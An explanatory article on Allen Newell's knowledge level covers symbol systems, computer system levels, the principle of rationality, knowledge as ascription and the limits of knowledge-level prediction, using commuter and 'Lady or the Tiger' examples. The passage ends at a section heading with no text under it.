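# The knowledge level: describing intelligent agents by their goals and knowledge

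## The problem in AI that the knowledge level was meant to solve

The knowledge level is a way of describing an intelligent system by what it knows and what it wants, leaving aside how its program works. For example, an observer might say that a chess program moved its queen because it knew a bishop was attacking the queen and wanted to keep her. The same explanation would fit many programs that work differently, as well as a human player. Allen Newell, an American computer scientist and psychologist, proposed the idea on 19 August 1980 at Stanford University, in the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The address appeared in print in 1981 and again in 1982.

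Newell had by then worked on AI for a quarter of a century. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the start of that work to the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, where Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw made an early IBM calculator print simulated radar maps for an air-defence laboratory. From the maps they learned that a computing machine could handle symbols as well as numbers. With Herbert Simon, who came to RAND as a consultant in 1952, they later wrote the Logic Theorist, which produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem in August 1956. Newell and Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science.

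In his address *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) asked what a system has when it has knowledge. He told his audience that his answer should sound familiar, because he had drawn it from the way AI researchers already talked about their programs.

### Data structures, programs and representations

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A data structure is an arrangement of information in the computer's memory, which the instructions read and change. A chess program might store the position as a table of 64 numbers, one for each square, showing which piece, if any, stands there. The number 4 stands for a rook only because every part of the program that uses the table treats a 4 as a piece that moves in straight lines and can be captured.

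AI researchers used "representation" to mean a data structure together with at least the operations that read and write it. Newell thought this usage was clear, almost technical. "Knowledge" had no such definition. Researchers spoke of "knowledge engineering" and "knowledge sources", but they mostly used "knowledge" as a loose name for whatever a representation holds.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that every generally intelligent system will turn out, when analysed, to be a physical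 symbol system, and that any physical symbol system large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. If the hypothesis is right, we know what kind of machine can be intelligent, but we still lack a definition of the knowledge that such a machine has.

### Three signs of confusion

Newell thought that AI's ideas about knowledge and representation were unsatisfactory, and he gave three pieces of evidence. One was that researchers tended to treat representation as the source of real intelligence. They often said that programs could search through possibilities but could not invent their own representations. Newell granted that this was partly true, but he compared the attitude to belief in a homunculus, a little person inside the head who does the thinking and whose own thinking then needs explaining.

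His example was the mutilated checkerboard. An ordinary board has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and can be covered by 32 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program that represents the task as ways of laying down dominoes has an enormous number of layouts to try; even the whole board can be covered in over 12 million ways, according to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The covering is therefore impossible, which is easy to see when the task is represented as the number of squares of each colour.

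The puzzle had been a standing challenge since John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described it in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (1964). He pointed out that it is easy to state in formal logic, but that the counting argument that solves it does not translate readily into logic. He conjectured that proof-finding programs would have great difficulty with it. Newell reported that by 1980 nobody had even formulated the task of finding the good representation in a way that let a program attempt it. Many in the field inferred that this task required a new kind of intelligence.

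McCarthy's conjecture has held up well for general methods. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) encoded the puzzle as a formula of true-or-false variables, one for each place where a domino could lie, and gave it to a modern general-purpose solver. For a board of 20 by 20 squares, the solver's proof of impossibility had more than 65 million clauses (a clause is a single "this or that or that" statement). They also generated proofs that carry a running count from column to column, and this method scaled beyond boards of 1,000 by 1,000, but people had supplied the idea of counting.

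AI systems can now find a better representation as well. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, gave a coding agent sample formulas from one family of problems at a time and asked it to write a solver for that family alone. Many of the resulting solvers first recover the structure that the encoding had hidden, such as a board with pieces on it, and then reason about that structure directly. On the mutilated chessboard, the best of them solved all five test instances, while the conventional baseline solved two. The agent had an advantage, since the puzzle and its solution have been in print for decades. Even so, a general-purpose system can now find a better representation as part of an ordinary programming task, which counts against the belief that doing so needs a special kind of intelligence. The choice of representation still affects how well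 a system solves a problem. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) tested eight language models, varying only the wording and form of each problem, and the models did better when each problem came in the form that suited it best.

Newell's next piece of evidence was a quarrel about logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method of proof designed for machines. It has one rule, which combines statements such as "it is raining or the road is dry" and "it is not raining or the match is off" to yield "the road is dry or the match is off". To prove a statement, a program adds the statement's denial to what it has been told and keeps applying the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Researchers hoped that resolution would be a general method of reasoning. Within about five years, Newell recalled, they saw that it was too weak for theorems that people find hard, and for other work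 such as planning a robot's actions.

The reaction, whose slogan was "uniform procedures will not work", did some good by driving the development of new programming languages for AI. But it also left people feeling that logic itself was bad for AI. Newell thought this confused how a system processes knowledge with how that knowledge is represented. Resolution is a way of searching for proofs, and it can be hopelessly slow. Bryant and colleagues note that, for the usual encoding of the checkerboard, every resolution proof must grow exponentially with the size of the board. That slowness is a problem with processing, and logic can still be used to state exactly what a system knows, even if the system does not reason by logic.

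The last piece of evidence was a survey. In 1978 Ron Brachman, of the research firm BBN, and Brian Smith, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, decided to ask everyone working on knowledge representation what they thought they were doing. They planned to print the results in the newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. Their questionnaire, which Smith (1978) also issued as a report titled *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?*, took an hour or two just to read. One question dealt directly with Newell's subject. It listed the world, a person's thinking about the world, the language the person uses, "an abstract thing called 'knowledge about the world'", a computer's data structures, the program that works on them, and the behaviour that results when the program runs. Respondents had to say which of these represents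 which.

About 80 replies came back. Many were written on behalf of whole projects, and a typical reply ran to about ten single-spaced pages. In *Special issue on knowledge representation* (February 1980), Brachman and Smith described the outcome as "an astounding range and variety of opinions". One respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI". Newell found no consensus in the replies on any substantive question, nor any small set of underlying disagreements that would explain the range of views.

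It is unclear how much this proves. Smith had warned that if the survey found no coherence, the editors could conclude only that they had failed to find it. Newell did not see the diversity as a scandal or even a crisis, since sciences often go through such periods. He admitted that the same evidence could be read to mean that it was too early to resolve the disagreements and that most people should work on something else. He was struck that all three disputes were about representation, with logic in a supporting role, and that hardly anyone was asking about knowledge. He treated knowledge as one way to approach the confusion and did not claim that it had to come first.

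### Computer system levels

Newell approached the question with an idea from computer engineering, where people describe the same machine at several levels. The lowest is the device level, which describes electrons and magnetic domains. Above it is the circuit level, with currents and voltages, and then the logic level, with bits, the zeros and ones that stand for low and high voltages. The upper part of the logic level, called the register-transfer level, deals with whole rows of bits. Next is the program level, which Newell also calls the symbol level. It describes data structures and the processes that work on them. The configuration level is outside this sequence and describes only how much data flows between processors and memories.

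Each level has a medium, which is the stuff that gets processed, and components that do the processing. It has laws of composition, which govern how components fit together into a system, and laws of behaviour, which give the system's behaviour from its structure and the behaviour of its parts. Newell set out two neighbouring levels in these terms:

| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level |
|---|---|---|
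| Medium | Rows of bits | Symbols and expressions |
| Components | Registers (small stores) and functional units such as adders | Memories and operations |
| Laws of composition | Paths for transferring data between components | Designation and association, by which symbols stand for things and link to one another |
| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations | Interpretation of instructions in sequence |

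A level can be defined on its own terms, which is why a programmer can do good work without understanding logic circuits, and a designer of logic circuits can do good work without understanding electricity. A level can also be defined by reducing it to the level below. For instance, an instruction to add two numbers is a basic operation at the symbol level, but one level down it is a transfer of two rows of bits from registers into an adder and of a third row back out. Newell held that neither definition is more fundamental, and that both must exist and agree with each other.

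Four features are common to all these levels, and they matter later because the knowledge level turns out to lack every one of them:

- A full description of a system at one level, with its starting state and inputs, fixes what the system will do.
- The behaviour of the whole comes from components that each act locally on the medium.
- Variety of behaviour comes from variety of structure, that is, from the many ways of assembling a few types of component.
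- The medium is passive: a stored bit stays as it is until some component changes it.

Newell regarded levels as facts about the physical world rather than as points of view, because only some systems can be described at a given level. Most possible electronic circuits have no description at the logic level, in terms of bits, and engineers have to build the ones that do, whereas any physical object can be described by its mass alone. He also stressed that levels are approximations. For example, a failing transistor can make a program misbehave in a way that nothing in the program explains.

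In this scheme, the symbol level had to describe both what a system knows and how it stores that knowledge and finds it when needed. The checkerboard problem shows how much these can differ. A complete description of the board already contains everything required to show that the covering is impossible, yet a program may search almost forever without showing it. Newell proposed using a separate level for each.

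### Simon, and McCarthy and Hayes

Newell presented the split as a refinement of older ideas and named the people he took them from, including Simon. Simon had argued since the 1940s that when a system adapts well to its surroundings, its behaviour comes to depend on the task it faces, which hides its inner structure. An observer can learn a lot about a city's streets and traffic from a good taxi driver's route, but almost nothing about how the driver's memory works. The observer can therefore predict such a system from its goals and surroundings without examining its inner workings. Newell and Simon had devoted a chapter to this idea in *Human Problem Solving* (1972).

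The other source was the distinction in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) between the epistemological and heuristic parts of intelligence. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solutions and decides what to do. To isolate the first part, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", named for the motto "Show me", which never looks for proofs itself. A human experimenter presents the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts once they prove that it should.

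McCarthy and Hayes also defined a kind of adequacy for each part. A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if it can be used in practice to express the facts that the person or machine actually has. A description of the world as interacting particles fails this test, even if it is true, because nobody can use it to say that John is at home. A representation is heuristically adequate if its language can also express the reasoning the system goes through to solve a problem. McCarthy and Hayes proposed this second definition only tentatively and did little with it.

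Newell accepted that his distinction between the knowledge a problem requires and the processing that brings that knowledge to bear in time was close to theirs, and he allowed that they might see his theory as only a refinement of it. He disagreed with McCarthy about logic. McCarthy's research programme took logic to be the right form for representing knowledge, so it treated the question of whether knowledge could be made explicit at all as a question of how to write it in logic. Newell considered logic one form among many, alongside models, pictures and chemical notation. He had once suggested to McCarthy in public that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, not for intelligent agents to reason with, and McCarthy "denied it flat out".

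Newell gave knowledge a computer system level of its own, directly above the symbol level, which neither source had done. The medium of this level is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is a principle of rationality, under which an agent chooses actions that it knows will lead to its goals.

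## How a knowledge-level description predicts behaviour

Newell hypothesised that a distinct computer system level lies immediately above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium and the principle of rationality as its law. He called this a scientific claim that might turn out to be anywhere from "dead wrong to slightly askew".

"Distinct" means that people can describe a system at this level without mentioning data structures, just as they can describe it at each lower level in that level's own terms. "Computer system level" implies that the level is real, which others dispute. "Immediately above the symbol level" means that anything with a knowledge-level description is also a symbol system, and that researchers can work out what in the program corresponds to its knowledge and goals.

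People use such descriptions every day. In one of Newell's examples, a person waiting in a restaurant says that a friend knows where the place is and promised to come, and cannot understand why she hasn't arrived. The speaker attributes knowledge and a goal to the friend, and is puzzled because the action that should follow from them has not happened.

### The parts of an agent

A system described at the knowledge level is an agent. It has a physical body, a body of knowledge and a set of goals.

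The agent interacts with its surroundings through its physical body. Newell usually treated this body as a set of possible actions for simplicity, but it can be any physical system. A robot arm, for example, may have hundreds of moving parts, but the knowledge-level description leaves out their complexity and treats the agent simply as able to set the arm moving.

The body of knowledge is like a memory in that the agent keeps whatever it knows and can add to it by acting. But its capacity is unlimited, and it has no internal structure or encoding. Newell therefore preferred not to call it a memory, and he regarded even "body of knowledge" as little more than a manner of speaking.

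Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) later strengthened the idealisation in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, a paper about their program for general intelligence. They added that nothing limits the agent's ability to use its knowledge, so whatever it has learned is available for every later goal. Real machines have limited time and memory, so they can only approximate such an agent. The paper defines a system's intelligence as how closely it approximates this ideal, and its generality as the range of goals, knowledge and interactions it can have. By these definitions, a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is highly intelligent but hardly general.

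A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs in the environment that the agent tries to bring about. Its content can be the same as that of other knowledge. For example, a woman might know that she was at the office by nine yesterday and want to be there by nine today. Newell distinguished goals from other knowledge only because they play a different role in choosing actions. If one goal serves another, as catching a bus serves getting to work, that connection is also part of the agent's knowledge.

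Every agent has these parts, connected in the same way, and nobody can build a more complex agent by adding more of them. Two agents with the same body and surroundings can therefore differ only in what they know and want.

### The principle of rationality

A knowledge-level description of an agent predicts behaviour from its knowledge and goals using one law: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

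The word "knows" restricts the law to connections the agent is aware of. A thirsty man will not dig for a spring if he does not know it is there. "Will lead to" assumes that the agent can tell what an action will bring about, so the law must be extended to cover risk and uncertainty.

By "selects", Newell meant that an action joins a set of candidates, which he called the selected set, not that the agent performs it. The action the agent does perform will come from this set, and if only one action is left in it, the prediction is exact. The agent must also be physically able to carry out the action, but an obstacle affects what it selects only if it knows about the obstacle. A commuter who hasn't heard about a bus strike still selects the bus and goes to the stop, but can't take the bus.

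The law does not describe a mechanism. Newell compared it with Fermat's principle in optics, by which light takes the quickest path between two points. Physicists can use that principle to predict where a ray will go without following the light through each point inside a lens. The principle is also compatible with a detailed causal account of the same ray.

The comparison is limited because Fermat's principle picks out the path that takes the least time, while the principle of rationality has no notion of "best". Some later readers have added one. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, describe the observer as working out the most probable and efficient path to the agent's goals, within limits, which they call the agent's optimal behaviour. This is a stronger principle than Newell's. Under Newell's principle, an agent that knows two routes to work selects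 both, even if one is twice as long as the other, unless it also has the goal of saving time.

Newell added two auxiliary principles for common situations that the main one does not cover:

- Equipotence of acceptable actions: if several actions would each lead to a goal, the agent selects all of them.
- Preference of joint goal satisfaction: if the agent has two goals, it selects the actions that would achieve both. In mathematical terms, it takes the intersection of the two selected sets.

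Suppose that a woman wants to reach her office by nine and to spend less than ten dollars on the way. She knows that a taxi or a bus would get her there in time, and that walking would take too long. She also knows that the bus costs three dollars, that walking is free and that a taxi costs twenty-five. The first goal gives one selected set, the second goal gives another, and the intersection contains a single action:

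by nine: {taxi, bus}

under ten dollars: {bus, walking}

both: {taxi, bus} ∩ {bus, walking} = {bus}

An observer who knows all this can predict that she will take the bus without knowing how she reasons. Now suppose she wrongly thinks that a taxi costs eight dollars. Her second set becomes {taxi, bus, walking} and the intersection becomes {taxi, bus}, so the observer can predict only that she will not walk. If she also wants to make as little effort as possible, and the taxi stops at her door, then taking the taxi is the only action left. Newell pointed out that general goals, such as saving effort, saving money or keeping things simple, often narrow several otherwise equally good actions to one.

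The method can fail, however. If she knows the buses have stopped running, her selected sets are {taxi} and {walking}. These sets have no action in common, and the two auxiliary principles do not determine what she does.

Such predictions also depend heavily on getting the goals right. Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level - A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*, reports an objection by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who thought that small errors about an agent's goals could lead to large errors in prediction. For example, an observer might think that the commuter has to arrive by half past eight, a deadline only a taxi could meet. His two sets would then be {taxi} and {bus, walking}, which have no action in common, so a mistake of half an hour would leave him with no prediction. How much this matters depends on how well observers can find out what agents want.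 Newell was fairly optimistic. He thought that goals are relatively stable, that an observer can infer them from past behaviour, and that human adults can sometimes say what their goals are.

### The definition of knowledge

Knowledge is the medium of the knowledge level, which an agent uses to choose its actions. Newell defined it by this role, as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" such that an observer can compute the agent's behaviour from the principle of rationality.

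Newell defined knowledge as whatever can be ascribed to an agent such that its behaviour can be computed according to the principle of rationality. An observer ascribes the knowledge, which can take any form, such as a list of facts, a map or a remembered scene. The test of the ascription is whether it predicts the agent's behaviour. Newell called this a functional definition because it identifies knowledge by what it does rather than by what it is made of.

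The definition does not require knowledge to be true. Many philosophers have defined knowledge as justified true belief, and Newell accepted that by their standard AI deals only in beliefs. He followed the usual practice in AI of treating all knowledge as possibly wrong. The commuter's mistaken belief about the taxi fare counts as knowledge because an observer needs it to predict what she will do.

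At the knowledge level, what a system knows depends on what it could do. Programmers might say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. Newell took this to mean that the program's present processes, however long they worked on its present data, would never lead it to choose the move that avoids the draw. A system can also have knowledge that would take too long to extract to be of any use. Newell compared this with the linguist Noam Chomsky's notion of competence, a speaker's underlying grasp of a language.

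A system also does not need to store what it knows as explicit statements. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, explained that designers can do the reasoning in advance and build the results into procedures, so that the finished system only acts as if it were drawing inferences. For example, a lift that returns to the ground floor early every morning behaves as if it knew that people were about to arrive, although its memory may contain no statement about people or mornings. An observer can still predict where the lift will go by treating it as if it had that knowledge.

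The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion from machines like this. As Kirsh describes his position, theories of knowledge "too often chase fictions", because carefully tuned control systems could produce most intelligent behaviour without using concepts. If Brooks is right, designers may have little use for knowledge-level theories, but an observer could still ascribe knowledge to the finished robot and predict its behaviour.

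Another objection, which Basden quotes from the computer scientist Brian Gaines, is that rationality, goals and knowledge can each be defined only in terms of the others. This is true of the definitions, since knowledge is whatever makes the principle of rationality work, and the principle is about knowledge and goals. But the predictions can still be tested, because an observer can often tell what an agent knows before it acts. For instance, the observer may see the commuter read a timetable, and the commuter may then do something the observer did not expect. The circularity is a problem when the observer revises the goals afterwards to fit whatever happened, because then no behaviour could count against the description.

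### The observer and the agent

Newell illustrated the use of knowledge with a diagram of two parties, an observer and an agent. It works as follows:

1. The observer credits the agent with knowledge K and goals G. The observer can also see the agent's surroundings and what actions are open to it.
2. From these, the observer uses the principle of rationality to predict what the agent will do.
3. If the observer is right, the agent behaves as if it had K and G. What it physically contains is a symbol system, S, which works out what to do.
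4. The observer is an agent too, since on this theory only agents can have knowledge or ascribe it. Its own knowledge, K′, includes K and G and the fact that they belong to the other party. What the observer physically contains is another symbol system, S′, which works out what anyone with K and G would do.

A third person who could look inside both parties would find their symbol systems, S and S′, but would not find the knowledge K as a physical structure in either of them. Each party has K because its symbol system lets it act as if it had K.

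The observer uses its own symbol system to predict what the agent will do, by putting itself in the agent's place. The agent's knowledge is mostly about its surroundings, which the observer can also see. So the observer imagines having the agent's goals, works out what it would do in those surroundings, and predicts that action instead of carrying it out. This requires no theory of the agent's mind and no model of its program, which is why Newell thought that the knowledge level arises quite naturally, however abstract it may sound. The observer must still be able to hold someone else's goals in mind without acting on them. Newell noted that this takes some effort, and cited the psychologist Jean Piaget's early work on egocentrism in children.

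The procedure suits people because they usually know very little about what goes on inside one another's heads but share an environment, such as the same streets and timetables. Newell described the knowledge level as an attempt to build the best model of an agent from information outside it. The agent's goals are the exception, because they are internal and the observer has to discover them some other way.

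The observer's own abilities limit the prediction. As Newell put it, to ascribe the knowledge in some structure is to ascribe "whatever the observer can know" from that structure. If a man sees the commuter studying a bus timetable, he credits her with what he would have learned from it. If she notices a quick connection that he would have missed, he will mispredict her route even though he has followed the method correctly. Similarly, a weak chess player watching a grandmaster can see the whole board and knows that the grandmaster wants to win, but often cannot predict the next move.

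### Why knowledge is not a structure in memory

It may seem odd to say that the agent contains no knowledge, rather than that the symbol system S is the knowledge. At the lower levels, an engineer with the right instruments could point to the medium, whether voltages, bits or symbolic expressions.

Newell argued that no finite structure could hold an agent's knowledge. Such a structure would have to contain every truth about the world that could lead the agent to choose an action, so it would need at least as much variety as those truths.

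Newell's example was a chess position. A reasonably intelligent player who wants to win might need to know whether the queen can take the pawn now or next move, or whether she could take it if the bishop moved or the rook were captured at some point. There is no end to the list of such questions.

Newell himself raised the objection that the player and the position are both finite, so the player cannot contain an unlimited amount of anything. He replied that an observer cannot say in advance how many truths about the position will be available to the player, because that would require a model of the player's internal processes, which a knowledge-level description leaves out. The observer can only judge what the player might know by what the observer could find out, and does not know in advance how much that will be.

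This reply shows that the observer cannot set a limit on the player's knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge is infinite, which is the claim it was meant to defend. Basden, in *The Knowledge Level - The First Twenty Years* (2001), also suggests that an observer should treat the knowledge as infinite because nobody can know beforehand which inferences the agent will make. Newell imagined writing out an agent's knowledge as a table listing the right actions for every goal and every state of the world, and he said that the table would have to be infinite. This is not strictly true for chess. The rules allow only a finite number of positions, so the table for a player whose only goal is to win would be finite, though far too big for anyone to build. In a footnote, Newell allowed that agents with finite knowledge are possible, but he thought they would be "extraordinarily limited".

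The conclusion that knowledge is not a structure holds even where the table would be finite, because the player does not contain the table. The player has a much smaller structure, and processes that work out entries as the game requires them. Another player might work out the same entries from a quite different structure, and there would be no reason to call either structure the knowledge they share. Newell added that the processes have to be selective. A simple procedure that produced one entry after another would generate mostly uninteresting knowledge, whereas an intelligent agent generates what is relevant to the task.

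### Representation as knowledge plus access

If knowledge is abstract, something physical still has to do its work. This is the representation, which Newell defined as a symbol system that encodes a body of knowledge. He summed up the relation in a slogan:

Representation = Knowledge + Access

Access means delivering knowledge in a form that the agent can use to choose actions. This requires computation, which takes time and memory. In a printed telephone directory ordered by surname, finding the number for a name takes a few seconds, but finding the name for a number could require reading the whole book. A directory ordered by number has the opposite advantage. The two books contain the same knowledge and differ only in access. According to Newell, the time and memory needed for access depend on the representation and on which part of its knowledge is being delivered. Young and West apply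 the same distinction to people. If someone knows the answer to a question, it follows that they can give it, but the time they take depends on how they have stored the answer and how they retrieve it.

Newell held that an agent that knows a set of statements also knows everything that follows from them by logic, however difficult those consequences are to access. A beginner who has just learned the rules of chess would then know as much about the game as the world champion, including the best move in every position. Basden objects that this description leaves out expertise, such as an expert's plans and ability to spot important patterns. Newell could assign these to access rather than to knowledge, but then much of what people ordinarily call an expert's knowledge would not be knowledge in his sense.

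He accepted that the assumption is only an approximation. He said it works poorly for predicting what someone will know after a short time with a new set of mathematical axioms, but well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers. So knowledge-level predictions are most reliable when the agent can get at its knowledge easily, and become less reliable the harder it has to think to work out what to do from what it has been told.

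Newell also set out what each part of the knowledge level corresponds to at the symbol level. The first two columns below are his, and the third applies them to an imaginary travel app that gets its owner to work on time:

| Knowledge level | Symbol level | In a travel app |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The total symbol system | The whole app |
| Actions | Symbol systems with transducers (devices that link a program to the world) | The routines that book a taxi or sound an alarm |
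| Knowledge | Symbol structures plus their processes | The stored timetable, with the routines that search it |
| Goals | Knowledge of goals | A record that the owner must arrive by nine |
| Principle of rationality | The total problem-solving process | Everything the app does to find, compare and choose journeys |

A goal is itself knowledge, so it has no separate kind of counterpart at the symbol level. It includes knowledge of the desired state and the knowledge that this state is desired. It may also include, for example, knowledge of useful methods and earlier attempts, though Newell thought it made little difference whether these counted as part of the goal.

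The rows do not necessarily correspond to separate parts of the travel app. The app may have no single component that makes it rational, and it may use the same routine both to find a journey and to choose it. Newell expected the uniform surface of the knowledge level to hide a patchwork of intricate mechanisms, "much like the smooth skin of a baby" under a microscope.

### Logic as a tool of analysis

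If a representation can take almost any form, researchers need a way to state exactly what knowledge it contains. Newell used logic for this, whether or not the agent itself reasons in logic.

Besides slow proofs, logic has another drawback as a representation inside an agent. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, and in general no finite amount of effort is guaranteed to find and remove one.

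Logic has a great advantage for researchers analysing knowledge because both parts of the representation are explicit: the statements and the rules of inference that derive further statements from them. Newell pointed out that with a photograph or a page of English, researchers have the data but do not know the procedures people use to get knowledge from it. He even claimed that determining exactly what knowledge a data structure holds "requires the use of logic".

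Newell applied this to a new textbook by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. He thought the book was exactly right to use logic as a common language for discussing representations of all kinds. But it introduced logic together with resolution, a machine method of proof, which suggested to readers that logic was mainly something for programs to reason with, and Newell thought that was "just wrong".

A puzzle of John McCarthy's shows why someone might prefer another representation. A program is told that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat dialled it. It should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number, since Pat may not know that the two are the same. In an obvious logical formulation, the program can replace "Mike's number" with "Mary's number" wherever it occurs, so it wrongly concludes that Pat knows Mary's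 number. Newell proposed giving the program a model of Pat as an agent with a store of information inside. The store contains the number but not the fact that Mary shares it, so the program avoids the error. He admitted that his treatment was "a little cavalier". Other researchers had pointed out that if the program knows only that Pat has either Mike's number or his address, it is unclear what to put in the store. Newell answered that the program must then describe the possible models instead of building one, as it would for a box that is painted either red or blue inside.

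The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) says that computer scientists are now familiar with the distinction between analysing a reasoning problem in logic and writing a program to solve it. McCarthy thought that a logical account would help people understand a problem even if the program did not work by proving theorems. To that extent he agreed with Newell, despite their dispute over logic.

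It is less clear that every kind of knowledge needs a logical analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many AI researchers see no need for one, and that the products of machine learning typically have no discernible relation to logic. People who design a representation by hand can say what its symbols stand for and which processes use them, and can then use logic to spell out what it contains. If a system has learned from data instead, researchers may be able to write down in logic what they ascribe to it from the outside, but they cannot read those statements directly off its internal workings.

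### Four differences from the lower levels

The knowledge level lacks all four features that the lower levels share. Newell called these differences surprises, but thought the idea of a computer system level could be extended to include the knowledge level.

One circuit or program behaves differently from another because engineers assembled it differently, but an agent described at the knowledge level has no significant internal structure to vary. Basden finds this contrast too sharp, because a program also behaves differently when it has different data, and knowledge has a structure of its own. Both points are fair, but a knowledge-level description still contains no arrangement of parts that someone could change to alter the agent's behaviour.

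An agent's behaviour also comes from one law that applies to all of its goals and knowledge at once, rather than from components that act locally.

Knowledge is not a passive medium, because it exists only through processes that interpret symbols and use them to select actions. A list of symbols, by contrast, is something anyone can copy onto a blackboard and look at. Basden replies that a person can walk into a room and see five theorems on the blackboard, not just marks. But someone who had never learned any mathematics would see only the marks, so seeing the theorems depends on processes in the reader, as Newell claimed.

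A complete description of an agent's knowledge and goals does not always determine what the agent will do. It may leave several actions open, or may not single out any action. Newell called this the radical incompleteness of the knowledge level and considered it essential to the theory.

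## When goals and knowledge do not settle what an agent does

During a bus strike, the commuter who wants to reach her office by nine and spend less than ten dollars cannot do both, because the taxi costs twenty-five dollars and walking takes too long. An observer who knows her goals and everything she knows about the strike still cannot predict what she will do. Newell saw that preferences between goals would cover such cases. She might care more about being on time than about money, for example. He meant preferences that no further goal explains. If she wants to be punctual only because latecomers lose a day's pay, both of her goals serve the larger goal of having more money, and the observer can predict from her knowledge of wages and fares that she will take the taxi.

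When an agent is uncertain, an observer needs still more information to predict what it will do. Suppose the union may call off the strike at the last minute, and the commuter puts the chance at one half. If she waits at the stop and the bus comes, she pays three dollars. If it doesn't come, she is late, which she minds as much as losing forty dollars. Her average loss from waiting is therefore $21.50, compared with a certain $25 for the taxi. Newell mentioned two rules from decision theory for choices like this. An agent that goes by expected value compares the averages and waits. An agent that minimises its greatest possible loss compares forty dollars with twenty-five and takes the taxi. The observer has to know which rule she follows, and he can't infer this from her knowledge of the buses.

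Newell did not think that any number of additions would yield a principle that settles every choice: "No such principle exists." An agent in the real world may not know which of its actions lead to its goals, and for some choices even complete knowledge may not determine the action.

### The princess and the two doors

Newell took his example from "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a short story by Frank Stockton. A king catches his daughter's lover and sends him to a public arena, where he must open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he will marry. The night before, the princess finds out which door is which, and that the woman is her chief rival in beauty. On the day, she gives her lover a slight nod towards one of the doors, and he goes straight to it. Stockton ends the story by asking which door she chose.

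The princess has all the relevant information, including what is behind each door and that her lover will follow her signal. She wants him to live and does not want to lose him to her rival, but neither door achieves both. A model that contained all her knowledge would still not predict which door she will choose. Newell did not consider this a flaw in the model, because "the dilemma belongs to the princess". She resolved it somehow, but her goals and knowledge may not explain how.

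Adding a preference to the model would complete the description only if the princess had that preference before she nodded. If she would already rather see her lover dead than married to someone else, for example, she will send him to the tiger. But she may have had no settled preference until she decided, in which case an observer who credits her with one afterwards is only redescribing her choice. Newell's argument requires only that this is possible.

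When Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete, he meant that such cases are not rare, and that "entire ranges of behavior" may be describable only at the symbol level. These cases also differ from the errors that a failing transistor causes in a program, because nothing has broken down in the princess's case. A symbol-level account might trace her nod to which of two memories came to mind first, a detail that a description of her knowledge and goals would leave out.

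### Why a complete list of preferences is no cure

Decision theorists can close such gaps by assuming that the agent has a utility function, which gives a number to every possible outcome, and that it picks whatever scores highest. With a rule for ties, this always determines a choice. Newell accepted in a footnote that formal systems of this kind can appear to do what he wanted. He rejected them because they assume the agent has a complete set of preferences that directly specify its choice in every combination of circumstances, an approach he said "actually abandons the enterprise".

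The commuter example shows what he thought would be lost. An observer who knows that she wants to be on time and to save money can predict how she will respond to news they have never seen her receive. If she learns that taxis now cost eight dollars, she will take one. An observer with a complete list of her preferences would instead find "taxi" under the entry for "strike, taxi at eight dollars". The prediction would be the same, but it would not draw on her reasons for travelling or what she knows about fares. The list could contain any entries, including ones that no goal would explain.

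The complaint is strongest against preferences that attach directly to actions. It is weaker against a theory that assigns utilities to a few outcomes, such as being late or poorer, and uses the agent's beliefs to connect its actions to those outcomes. Newell himself had allowed expected value, which requires such utilities, as an extension of his principle. Such a theory keeps the link between action, knowledge and goal, but it still assumes that the agent has already weighed every outcome against every other, which the princess may not have done.

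### Knowing everything that follows

The princess knew enough, but her goals conflicted. In other cases the goals are clear, and the description fails because it credits the agent with too much knowledge. This happens because Newell assumed logical closure, which means that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers had considered this idea many times and dropped it because counterexamples are so easy to find. Newell mentioned the logician Jaakko Hintikka and the AI researcher Robert Moore, who both insisted that someone can know one thing, and know that it implies another, without knowing the other. A man may know that his train leaves at 8:10 and that his watch runs five minutes slow, and still miss the train because he arrives when his watch shows 8:08 and takes that to be the correct time.

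Newell conceded the counterexamples but defended the theory as an approximation. It is good for predicting that a man can find his way to the bedroom of his own house, but poor for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. Dialling the number requires no inference. The prediction can fail because the theory assumes that an agent keeps whatever it has learned. The theory therefore idealises agents by leaving out forgetting as well as the effort of thinking.

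### Can a failed prediction count against the theory?

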